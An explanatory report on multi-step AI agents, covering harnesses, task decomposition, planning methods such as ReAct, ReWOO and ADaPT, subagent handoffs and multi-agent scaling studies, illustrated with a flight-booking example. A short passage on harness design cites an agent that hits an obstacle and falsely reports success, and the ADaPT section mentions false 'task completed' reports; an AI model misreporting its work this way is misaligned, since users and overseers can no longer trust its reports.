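# Multi-step reasoning in agentic AI: how splitting tasks changes what systems do and how they fail

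## What a multi-step AI agent system consists of

A multi-step AI agent system is software in which a language model works towards a goal through a series of actions. On its own, a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and produces text. Surrounding software can turn some of that text into actions, such as searching the web or changing a file, and feed the results back to the model so it can choose what to do next. Programmers use these systems to change code across many files, and companies use them to handle customers' requests.

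Most goals worth giving to an agent are too big for one action, so the model or the programmer has to split them into subtasks with some order between them, which is called decomposition. Decomposition lets a system do work that no single answer could finish, but it also creates more places where a run can fail.

### The parts

The model produces the decisions. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, it responds to one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls. It can write a request to use a tool, such as a structured line naming a flight-search function and a date, but it cannot run the tool.

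A tool is any outside function the model can request, such as a search engine, a database, a command line or a payment form. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools, stores state and stops the run. An agent is a model plus a harness, running in a loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. (Hugging Face calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding"; here "harness" includes them.) According to the United Nations University, a strong model in a poor harness can be less dependable on long tasks than a more modest model in a good one, so testing the model alone is not enough to judge the agent.

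*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request into one input and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the earlier input and sends it all to the model again. The run ends when the model returns a message to the user. The full record of decisions, actions and results in a run is called its trajectory.

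A model's context is the text it receives for one decision, and in this design it grows with every step. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each step adds 1,000. The hundredth call then contains 104,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together contain about 5.45 million, because every call repeats what came before. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Caching reduces the computation needed, because each new input begins with the old one unchanged and the provider can reuse earlier computation.

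A model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call, called its context window, and caching does not change this limit. When the conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that checks for overflow after every tool result. Compaction lets a long run continue, but it can drop details, such as a traveller's remark about a bad knee and aisle seats. The agent then can't use that detail in its next decision unless it looks it up again.

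A plan in such a system is often just more text. Codex gives the model a tool for updating its task plan, which the model calls like any other tool. The basic loop doesn't force the next action to match the plan.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for a system to count as a harness: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The paper's motivating case is an agent that hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. A harness that checks for a booking reference before it accepts "your flight is booked" meets the last condition. An instruction to be truthful would not be enough, because the model could ignore it.

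Larger systems add two roles, the orchestrator and the subagent. An orchestrator is the model or program that splits the goal, assigns subtasks, collects results and decides what happens next. A subagent is an agent that receives a subtask and returns a result. Unlike a tool, it can reason, call tools and start further subagents. In the harness of *Agents' Last Exam*, the main agent uses tool calls to start, list, wait for and end subagents.

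### One task done three ways

Suppose a traveller in Lisbon needs a flight to Oslo that lands before 6 p.m. on Thursday and costs at most €250, including a suitcase.

When a system gives a single answer, the model receives the request and writes a reply, but does not book anything. It has no timetable, so it can describe how to look for such a flight, or name an airline that flew the route when its training data were collected. It may also produce a flight number that looks right but does not exist.

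In a **fixed workflow**, a programmer writes the stages in advance and uses models in some of them. A model first extracts the origin, destination, date, latest arrival and price limit from the request. Code then queries a flight database and discards flights that land too late or cost too much. A model writes a short comparison of the remaining flights, code waits for the traveller to click on one, and code makes the booking. Every request goes through these same stages. If the programmer forgot that some fares exclude luggage, the workflow will offer a ticket for €180 that costs €265 with luggage, and it will repeat the mistake for every traveller until someone fixes that stage.

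In an **agent**, the model gets the request and a set of tools for searching flights, reading fare rules, booking, and asking the traveller questions. It searches Thursday's flights and finds the €180 fare, but drops it after reading in the fare rules that a suitcase costs €85. The next cheapest fare includes luggage, but the flight lands at 19:15. The agent then tries Torp, an airport about 110 kilometres south of Oslo, and finds a €205 fare with luggage. Because the traveller did not ask for Torp, the agent checks with them first. They agree, and it books the flight, reads the confirmation and reports the reference. No programmer told the agent to try Torp, and on another run it might never search there, or might book without asking.

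| | Single answer | Fixed workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the next step | There is none | The programmer, beforehand | The model, after each result |
| Number of model calls | One | Set by the code | Unknown until the run ends |
| If no fare fits | May name a flight anyway | Reports no result | Can change the search or ask |

The three differ by degree. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the single answer as the limiting case of an agent, with only one model call and no outside action. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide first published in December 2024 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends the simplest design that works and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. For most people booking an ordinary flight, the workflow is probably the better product once its luggage bug is fixed.

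### Who chooses the path, and how many agents walk it

Agent systems differ in whether someone wrote the steps in advance or the model chooses them during the run. They also differ in whether one agent or several do the work. These two differences are independent, but discussions of agents often conflate them.

A system can have one agent or several, on a fixed path or one chosen during the run, and the Oslo trip can illustrate all four combinations. The workflow above has a fixed path and no agents, only models inside stages. If one stage were given to an agent that searches freely, the system would have one agent, and the outer path would still be fixed. A programmer could also put two agents on a fixed path by having a searcher always pass its result to a booker. The agent that found Torp worked alone and chose its own path. With several agents, an orchestrator might choose the path as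 it goes, starting one subagent for each nearby airport and, after reading their results, another for night trains.

Anthropic's guide distinguishes workflows, which follow paths predefined in code, from agents, which direct their own process. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), a study of the load such systems put on computer hardware, uses three axes: whether a model or ordinary code directs the run, whether the path is static or dynamic, and whether the task takes one step or many. None of these axes measures the number of agents. On these axes, ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, is model-directed, dynamic and multi-step, while a standard document-retrieval pipeline is code-directed, static and single-step.

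Some systems fall between a fixed path and an open one. Anthropic describes a pattern in which a central model breaks down a task, delegates the pieces to other models and combines their results. It classifies this pattern as a workflow, although the central model chooses the subtasks during the run. The classification makes sense for the outer sequence of splitting, delegating and combining, which the programmer fixed, but seems odd for the subtasks. A system can be fixed at one level and open at the level below, so whether its path is fixed depends on the level one looks at.

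### "AI agents" and "agentic AI"

One influential terminology classifies systems by their number of agents. In *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) use "AI agent" for a single system that performs a well-defined task with tools, and "agentic AI" for several specialised agents that divide a goal, communicate and coordinate. They contrast a smart thermostat that holds a set temperature with a house in which separate agents for weather, energy prices and security adjust to one another. They classify personalised recommendation as an application of AI agents and cybersecurity incident response as an application of agentic AI.

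There is a reasonable case for separating AI agents from agentic AI, because several agents can misunderstand one another or compete for a shared resource, and a test built for one agent will not measure that. But Sapkota and colleagues tie the number of agents to other properties, including planning, memory and degree of autonomy, that need not occur together. One of their tables gives AI agents a single-step planning horizon, while their introduction describes AI agents as carrying out multi-step workflows. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early looping programs, appear in the introduction as examples of AI agents and in a later table as examples of agentic AI. A single coding agent that splits its goal, keeps a plan and revises it fits neither category well.

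Official usage differs in the same way. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* broadly agrees with Sapkota and colleagues that agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents, as does the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog. *What is agentic AI?*, from the American standards agency NIST, requires independent decisions and adaptation but sets no minimum number of agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to both single-agent and multi-agent designs. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) has the loosest definition, counting any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, with or without tools.

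Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, think the narrow definition is a mistake with legal consequences. A single model running in a loop with write access to a database can do damage, and a rule that covers only coordinated groups of agents would not apply to it. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, objects instead that computer science had already defined "intelligent agent" and "multi-agent system" in the 1990s, and that the new labels mostly hide that work.

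Osmond and Jego's broader definition of "agentic AI" suits this report better, because one agent can split a goal just as several can. The term here covers systems with one agent or many, and the number of agents is specified where it matters.

### From planning programs to orchestrators

Programs that split goals into smaller ones are about half a century older than the current vocabulary. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s, got its action sequences from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS represented each action by the conditions it requires and the facts it adds or removes, and searched for a sequence leading from the present state to the goal. Ten possible actions at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences, too many to try one by one, so STRIPS guided its search by means-ends analysis,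 which compares the present state with the goal and looks for actions that would reduce the difference. Planners of the mid-1970s, such as Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH and Austin Tate's NONLIN, instead started with broad tasks and broke them into more detailed ones. This approach led to the hierarchical task network, in which people write a library of methods, each stating how one large task breaks into smaller ones and in what order, and the planner applies them until only directly executable actions remain. For example, "travel to Oslo" becomes "buy a ticket, get to the airport, fly", and "buy a ticket" breaks down further. Such a planner can guarantee that a plan is valid within its own description of the world, but it can use only the methods and actions people gave it.

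Language models revived task splitting, and a model can now compose during a run the breakdown that the author of a task network had to write by hand. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that models solve more problems when a prompt gets them to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Later that year ReAct added actions between these written steps and fed the results back to the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) credits ReAct with formalising the loop that agents still use. Raj and colleagues cite early gains in success of 34% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 10% in WebShop, a mock online store. In 2023 AutoGPT and BabyAGI used GPT-4 as both planner and executor, to break an objective into subtasks and work through them. Consumer products followed more slowly. According to *Agentic AI* (Darous,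 2026), a survey for the French data protection authority, ChatGPT launched in November 2022 as only a language model, gained web browsing in March 2023, and gained a standard connection to outside applications only in June 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a desktop version of Codex for orchestrating several coding agents.

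## How a goal is split into subtasks

The planner is the part of an agent system that splits the goal into subtasks. It can be a separate model call with its own instructions, or a sentence or two that the agent writes before it acts.

### From a goal to a list of subtasks

A planner's input is text containing the goal, descriptions of the available tools, usually a few worked examples, and anything the system has already found out. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical planning prompt, which instructs the model to plan step by step, name a tool and an input for each step, and store each result under a label such as E1 or E2 so that later steps can use it. One of the paper's test questions was whether this year's Speaker of the US House of Representatives is older than last year's. A plan could be to look up the current Speaker in a document (E1), look up the previous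 one online (E2), find the ages of E1 and E2, and compare them. The model writes the whole plan before either name is looked up, and ordinary code fills in the names once the tools return them.

A usable subtask has an aim, inputs, a set of allowed tools, a completion test and a list of the subtasks it depends on. An instruction such as "sort out the hotel" gives an agent too little to work with. Suppose the traveller from Lisbon now wants the whole trip to Oslo arranged for at most €500. For the hotel search, the aim could be to find three rooms within walking distance of a meeting, and the inputs would be the dates and the meeting's address. The agent may use a hotel search and a map, but no payment form. The search is complete when each result shows an available room, the total price and the cancellation terms, and it can't start until the dates are fixed. ReWOO's plans lack a completion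 test, so a useless search result passes to the next step.

### A plan as a graph

Subtasks that depend on one another can be drawn as a graph. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) treats each tool call as a node and draws an arrow wherever one call needs another's result. This gives a directed acyclic graph, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Its depth is the number of calls in the longest dependent chain, and its breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth. The paper's example is the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. One call looks up Google, another looks up Instagram, a third finds Instagram's parent, and a fourth compares the two companies. The last three calls form the longest chain, so the depth is 3 and the breadth is 4/3.

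With durations added, the same graph shows how much time parallel work can save. The minutes below are invented for the Oslo trip.

| Subtask | Minutes | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fix the dates from the calendar | 2 | nothing |
| B. Search flights | 6 | A |
| C. Search hotels | 8 | A |
| D. Look up transfers from the arrival airport | 3 | B |
| E. Choose a combination under €500 | 4 | B, C, D |
| F. Book and check the confirmations | 5 | E |

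One agent needs 28 minutes to do all the subtasks in turn. The longest dependent chain is A, B, D, E, F, which takes 2 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 20 minutes, and no number of agents can finish sooner. Two agents can finish in 20 minutes if one searches flights and then transfers while the other searches hotels. This saves 8 minutes, or 29%, before counting the time it takes to brief the agents and combine their results.

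The longest chain also determines which improvements are worth making. Making the hotel search instant would save no time, because it is not on that chain. Halving the flight search time would save only one minute, because the chain through the hotel search takes 19 minutes and would then be the longest.

### When the splitting happens

A planner can write the graph before any work starts, or the graph can emerge as the agent goes along.

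In ReAct, the method behind the basic agent loop, the model splits the goal one step at a time, in the thoughts it writes between actions. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context and affects later choices. The model might write that it needs to search for one thing and then use the result to find another, but it can drop that plan at the next step. This makes ReAct flexible, but Yao, Zhao and colleagues (*ReAct*, 2022) found that the model kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions in some runs, and that an uninformative search disrupted its reasoning in others.

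Researchers also dispute where ReAct's early gains came from. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the test tasks, and finds little benefit from mixing reasoning with action. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could disrupt the results.

Plan-and-execute systems write a full plan first and then carry it out. In ReWOO, for example, a planner writes every step, workers run the tools, and a solver writes the answer from the plan and the results. Its main advantage over ReAct is that it uses fewer tokens. Suppose the instructions, examples and question take F tokens, and each step adds s tokens. Over k steps, a ReAct run reads about kF + sk(k − 1)/2 tokens, because each call repeats everything before it. ReWOO reads about 2F + ks, because it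 needs only one call to plan and one to answer. With F = 1,000, s = 200 and k = 20, ReAct reads about 58,000 tokens and ReWOO about 6,000. Using GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, Xu and colleagues measured 1,986 tokens per question for ReWOO and 9,795 for ReAct. ReWOO was also slightly more accurate (42.4% against 40.8%).

A full plan works badly when the planner knows little about the surroundings. Xu and colleagues give the example of putting a vase in a safe, in a room with more than two dozen drawers, shelves and other places to look. A planner that can't see the vase has to list every place it might be, while a step-by-step agent can stop searching once it finds the vase.

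Otani and colleagues compared step-by-step planning with writing a full plan at the start, using newer models that included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested about 3,000 questions over databases and Wikipedia, and let the full-plan version write a new plan whenever a tool call failed. They found no evidence that step-by-step planning was more accurate, and the full-plan version used a third to a half as many tokens. They suspect that full plans seemed brittle in earlier studies because those studies gave them no way to recover from failures. The result applies to well-defined questions, and Otani and colleagues expect that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory work. Their full-plan version also doesn't replan when a tool call returns a plausible but wrong answer, because that doesn't count as a failure.

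*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) splits a task only when it proves too hard. An executor first tries the whole task and ends by writing "task completed" or "task failed". After a failure, a planner breaks the task into subtasks, usually three to five, and the executor tries each one. The planner splits any failed subtask in the same way, down to a set depth. It joins subtasks with AND if all must succeed, or with OR if one is enough, as when the executor is looking for a mug that could be on the countertop or in a cabinet.

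With GPT-3.5, ADaPT completed 52% of tasks in TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items from their ingredients. A fixed plan completed 27% and ReAct 19%. ADaPT also split tasks further when the recipes were more complex, using an average of 1.9 levels of subtasks for recipes two levels deep and 2.8 for recipes three levels deep. These scores are dated, but the idea of planning only where it is needed does not depend on the model. It does require the executor to report its results accurately, because a false "task completed" prevents a split that would have helped. A failed first attempt must also be harmless, which it is when looking for a mug but may not be when changing a customer's account.

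In LLM-Modulo, a model drafts plans that outside critics must accept before anyone carries them out. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. "Hard" critics check correctness, for example whether the plan stays within budget or whether each action is possible when its turn comes. "Soft" critics check qualities such as style and fit with preferences. A controller collects the objections and sends them back to the model, which drafts again. In Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, this loop produced correct plans in 82% of cases within 15 rounds, whereas GPT-4 alone succeeded in about 12% of cases across a set of similar planning tests.

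Later results weaken the claim in that paper's title. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new planning tasks, each with a complete formal description of the possible actions. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks when every meaningful name was replaced with a random string, so familiar words explain little of its success.

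An outside checker is still useful because a language model can't guarantee that its plan is valid. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validation program before counting it. But a checker can only guarantee that a plan is valid under its own description of the world. If that description leaves out luggage fees, the checker will approve a plan that those fees push over budget.

| Method | When it splits the goal | What changes the split | A typical weakness |
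|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Before each action | Every new result | Repeats itself or drifts |
| ReWOO | Once, before any action | Nothing, in the original version | Guesses wrongly what a tool will return |
| ADaPT | After an attempt fails | A report of failure | Believes a false report of success |
| LLM-Modulo | Before any action, over several drafts | An objection from a critic | Misses whatever the critics don't check |

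Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed research on long agent tasks in *The Horizon Gap* and concluded that none of these approaches is best everywhere. They think the right choice depends mostly on how uncertain the environment is, with full plans suiting predictable settings. This seems plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it cleanly.

### How a split goes wrong

The simplest fault is a missing step. If the Oslo plan has no subtask for transfers, the agent may book a flight that lands after the last train. A plan can also include every step but put them in the wrong order. For example, the agent might pay for a non-refundable hotel before checking that any flight fits the dates.

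Hidden dependencies are harder to notice. In the table above, the flight and hotel searches run side by side. But if the hotel's reception closes at 10 p.m., the choice of hotel depends on the arrival time, so C depends on B as well as A. Adding that dependency makes the longest chain A, B, C, E, F, at 25 minutes, and parallel work saves only 3 minutes instead of 8. If the dependency is left out, the plan still finishes in 20 minutes, but the traveller may end up with a hotel they can't get into. Xu and colleagues found a similar fault in ReWOO. A plan would search Wikipedia for a person and then extract their age from the result, but the result sometimes didn't contain one.

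Subtasks can also each be sensible and still not achieve the goal together. Suppose the flight agent returns only its cheapest option, €180 to Torp, and the hotel agent returns a room for €260. The total of €440 fits the budget until transfers from Torp add €80 and bring it to €520. A €195 flight to the nearer airport, with €40 of transfers, would have made the total €495, but the flight agent had already discarded it. Both agents did what the plan required, but the plan was wrong to require only the cheapest option from each when the budget applied to the whole trip.

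Kambhampati and colleagues argue that real planning requires handling this kind of interaction, not just knowing what plans usually look like. A model can list the usual parts of a wedding from general knowledge, but someone still has to reconcile the venue, date, guests and budget, which constrain one another. When the researchers removed such interactions from their test problems, models produced workable plans more often. Results from Corrêa and colleagues show that newer models handle interactions far better when given a complete description of the problem. In the Oslo example, though, no one has written down the reception's closing time, so even a perfect planner could miss it.

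The size of the subtasks also matters. A fixed plan can fail if one subtask is too hard, a problem ADaPT addresses. Splitting the goal more finely may not solve this, because, as Chen and colleagues note, elaborate decomposition can give a step guidance that does not match what the step requires.

### Choosing the best next step, or looking ahead

Even with good subtasks, an agent has to decide which to do next. It can choose whatever looks best now or compare where each choice would lead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested how much this difference matters.

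They used questions about a knowledge graph, a database of things joined by labelled relations such as "Instagram, owned by, Meta". The agent starts at a thing named in the question and moves along relations until it reaches the answer. For each question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so an agent could not fail for lack of information. They kept the model and the surrounding system the same and changed only the rule for choosing moves:

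- **Single step** takes the move with the best immediate score.
- **Beam search** keeps the eight partial paths with the best total scores so far.
- **Lookahead** simulates two moves ahead for each option.
- **FLARE**, their own method, simulates 16 paths of up to three moves and has a model score each path as a whole. It credits those scores to the earlier moves, makes one move, and starts again.

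The researchers also looked for traps at the first move. A trap was an option that had one of the best immediate scores but led away from the answer, or to a much longer route, when a better option was available.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell into a first-move trap | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
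| Recovered after that error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Agents that chose the best-looking next step usually went wrong within two moves and almost never recovered. Beam search, which keeps more paths open, made the traps worse because it still ranked paths by their immediate scores. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the rules for choosing steps performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. Much of FLARE's advantage therefore comes from avoiding early mistakes, though it still failed to recover from about 70% of its first errors. On ComplexWebQuestions, one of the harder question sets, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with single steps to 71.8% with FLARE.

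Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. If the higher-scoring of two moves leads to nothing and the other leads to a reward of M one step later, a single-step agent gets zero however large M is. Beam search fails in the same way when there are more decoys than it can keep. With a width of eight, nine higher-scoring decoys push out the good path at the first move. Looking one step further solves both cases, but any fixed depth can still fail. If an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, rewards can be placed just beyond that range so that it misses at least (H − 1)/(k + 1) of them, rounded down. With H = 13 and k = 3, it misses at least three.

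These proofs concern the worst case and assume that a move's score need not reflect what happens later. The paper's broader claim, that reasoning is not planning, depends on that assumption. A model that thinks at length before acting may compare several futures in its own text, and its choice would then reflect more than the next step. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which predate most training in this kind of thinking. Corrêa and colleagues got plans of hundreds of steps from newer models without an external search procedure. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison on ALFWorld, a simulated household, a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded in 77.4% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for ReAct with FLARE and 61.3% for ReAct alone. Looking ahead clearly helps, but it may not need to be a separate part of the system.

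Writing a full plan in advance is also different from looking ahead, because the planner commits to one sequence of steps, while FLARE compares several before each move. On two of the same question sets, Otani and colleagues found that full plans were no more accurate than single steps.

### From test graphs to open tasks

Wang and colleagues designed their tests to remove the difficulties of ordinary work. The agent knew every available move and where it led, every problem had an answer, and a signal for judging paths was always available. They acknowledge that their results do not show how well the method works in open-ended settings. ALFWorld is somewhat closer to such settings, but it is still a predictable text game with a clear test of success.

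An agent arranging a trip or changing a company's software often can't simulate an action exactly, so it has to predict the result. Chen and colleagues report that these prediction errors accumulate as the agent looks further ahead. The agent also has to judge which future is better, and if it judges wrongly, it could choose a bad path with more confidence. Looking ahead also uses more tokens, and FLARE used about 21,000 per question on average. FLARE's remaining failures came mostly from looping or stopping too early, which looking further ahead may not fix.

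The finding about early mistakes probably applies to open tasks better than the percentages do, at least where early choices are hard to undo. Open tasks sometimes allow more recovery than the test graphs did, since an agent can cancel a hotel or restore an old version of a file, but they also include irreversible actions, such as sending an email. For the Oslo trip, the agent can search flights, hotels and transfers in any order at little risk, because searching doesn't commit the traveller to anything. It should compare complete trips before it makes the first non-refundable booking.

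## How subtasks are handed to other agents and combined

Once a planner has split the Oslo trip into subtasks, an orchestrator can do them all itself or give some to subagents. In a handoff, one agent passes a task description or a result to another. Each delegated subtask needs two handoffs, one to brief the subagent and one to return its result, and either can lose information.

### One subtask, from briefing to result

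To delegate the hotel search, the orchestrator starts a subagent with a tool call that contains a written briefing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account of the research feature in Claude, lists what a briefing needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The planner's hotel subtask already has an aim, a set of allowed tools and a completion test, so the orchestrator mostly has to copy these into the briefing and add an output format.

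The subagent sees this briefing, its tools and the results of its own searches. Willison, in *Subagents*, describes it as a fresh copy of the agent with a new context window and prompt. It can't see the orchestrator's conversation with the traveller. If the traveller mentioned a bad knee when asking for an aisle seat, the orchestrator may leave the knee out of a hotel briefing, and the subagent may pick a hotel at the top of a steep street.

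Details can be lost when the subagent reports back, too. Suppose it reads 60,000 tokens of hotel pages and returns 200. Keeping the rest out of the orchestrator's context is a major reason to use a subagent, and Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives this as a benefit of the built-in subagent that explores code. But if one hotel page gave the reception's closing time and the orchestrator didn't ask for it in the briefing, the subagent may leave it out.

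Vague briefings also waste work. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Some early runs started 50 subagents for a simple question. The engineers then required fuller briefings and added rules for how many agents and tool calls to use, such as one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and 2 to 4 subagents for a direct comparison.

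Even a full briefing may not be enough. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), an essay from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives the example of splitting the work of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird between subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that moves wrongly. Copying the user's request into both briefings may not fix this, because the request's meaning can depend on a long conversation and on files the orchestrator has read. Yan therefore recommends sharing the orchestrator's full trajectory. But the bird and the background could still have different styles, since neither subagent can see the other's small design choices.

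The orchestrator then has to combine the results, which may conflict. Suppose two subagents search different sites for the same room, and one reports a price of €150 and the other €175. The lower price might leave out a tax, or the higher one might include breakfast. If the subagents returned only the prices, the orchestrator has to query them again, open the pages itself or guess.

In Anthropic's system, the orchestrator combines the findings, decides whether they are sufficient and starts more subagents if they aren't. It waits for each batch to finish, so one slow search can delay the whole run, and it can't redirect a subagent that is already working.

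### What separate contexts gain and lose

Separate contexts let agents work at the same time. Anthropic's orchestrator starts three to five subagents together, and each can run several tools at once. These two changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Separate contexts also keep each agent's input short. Willison puts the usual context limit at about a million tokens but notes that models often score better on benchmarks below 200,000.

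The disadvantage is that agents must compress what they share into messages. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of agents made worse decisions than a single agent with the same facts. Researchers divided facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, who discussed it and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have settled the decision in favour of the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running other Claude models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The researchers designed these cases so that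 success depended on sharing information, so the loss in accuracy is probably smaller on most ordinary tasks.

Less is lost when subtasks don't need each other's results. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of one agent repairing a parser while another corrects documentation, each with its own files and tests. The slides contrast this with several agents all trying to fix the first fault that stops an operating system from starting. Those agents edit the same code and undo each other's work.

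### Five structures compared

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT tested how much the way agents are organised affects their success, comparing a single agent with four kinds of group. The averages below come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

| Structure | Contact between agents | How results are combined | Average turns | Average success |
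|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | Nothing to combine | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | None | Outputs joined without checking | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | Debate, then consensus | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | Each subagent with an orchestrator | The orchestrator checks and combines | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | With an orchestrator and some peers | The orchestrator, after peer exchanges | 44.3 | 45.2% |

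The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, and compute budgets were meant to match.

On average, the groups did about as well as a single agent, with a mean relative change of −0.3%, but the results varied greatly between tasks. The last two columns below show the relative change from the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

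| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

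Decentralised groups did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%).

The trajectories help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one subagent could study regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third studied the effects on operations. The orchestrator could then combine their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one at a time and often didn't get far enough.

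PlanCraft tasks have steps that depend on one another. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe lookup to one subagent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third subtask was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can already see the inventory.

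Kim and colleagues think that messages also use up tokens that agents need for reasoning. They report an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A single agent takes 7.2 turns, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn, while a centralised group takes 27.7 turns, which leaves about 170.

However, compute seems to have been less closely matched than the study describes. Single agents could take at most 10 iterations, while the three subagents in a centralised group could take up to 45 between them. The study also reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised groups. Since their success rates were almost equal, the groups seem to have used about three times as many tokens.

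### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents starts to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong single agent leaves fewer failures to fix, while the coordination overhead remains. The 45% figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts success from the properties of the task, the model and the structure. In its standardised units, the effect of adding agents is 0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent success). The effect reaches zero when single-agent success is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

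The results on software fixes fit this rule, since single agents averaged 52.2% and every kind of group did worse. But decentralised groups beat the single-agent average of 62.9% on office tasks, and centralised groups did much worse than single agents on command-line tasks, even though single agents averaged only 34.4%.

The statistics behind the threshold are also weak, so it is best treated as a rough guide. The 0.040 is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.487). The 0.236 is significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers allow for similarities among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). They call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term that passes the stricter test is the single agent's success rate on its own. Its positive coefficient shows that groups also do better on tasks where single agents do well, not that extra agents hurt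 performance.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised groups. This can't mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as single agents, which already fail on 53.4% of tasks.

Kim and colleagues define two measures of error amplification. The task-level factor is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and is about 1.1 to 1.3. For independent agents, the averages above give 63.0/53.4, or 1.18.

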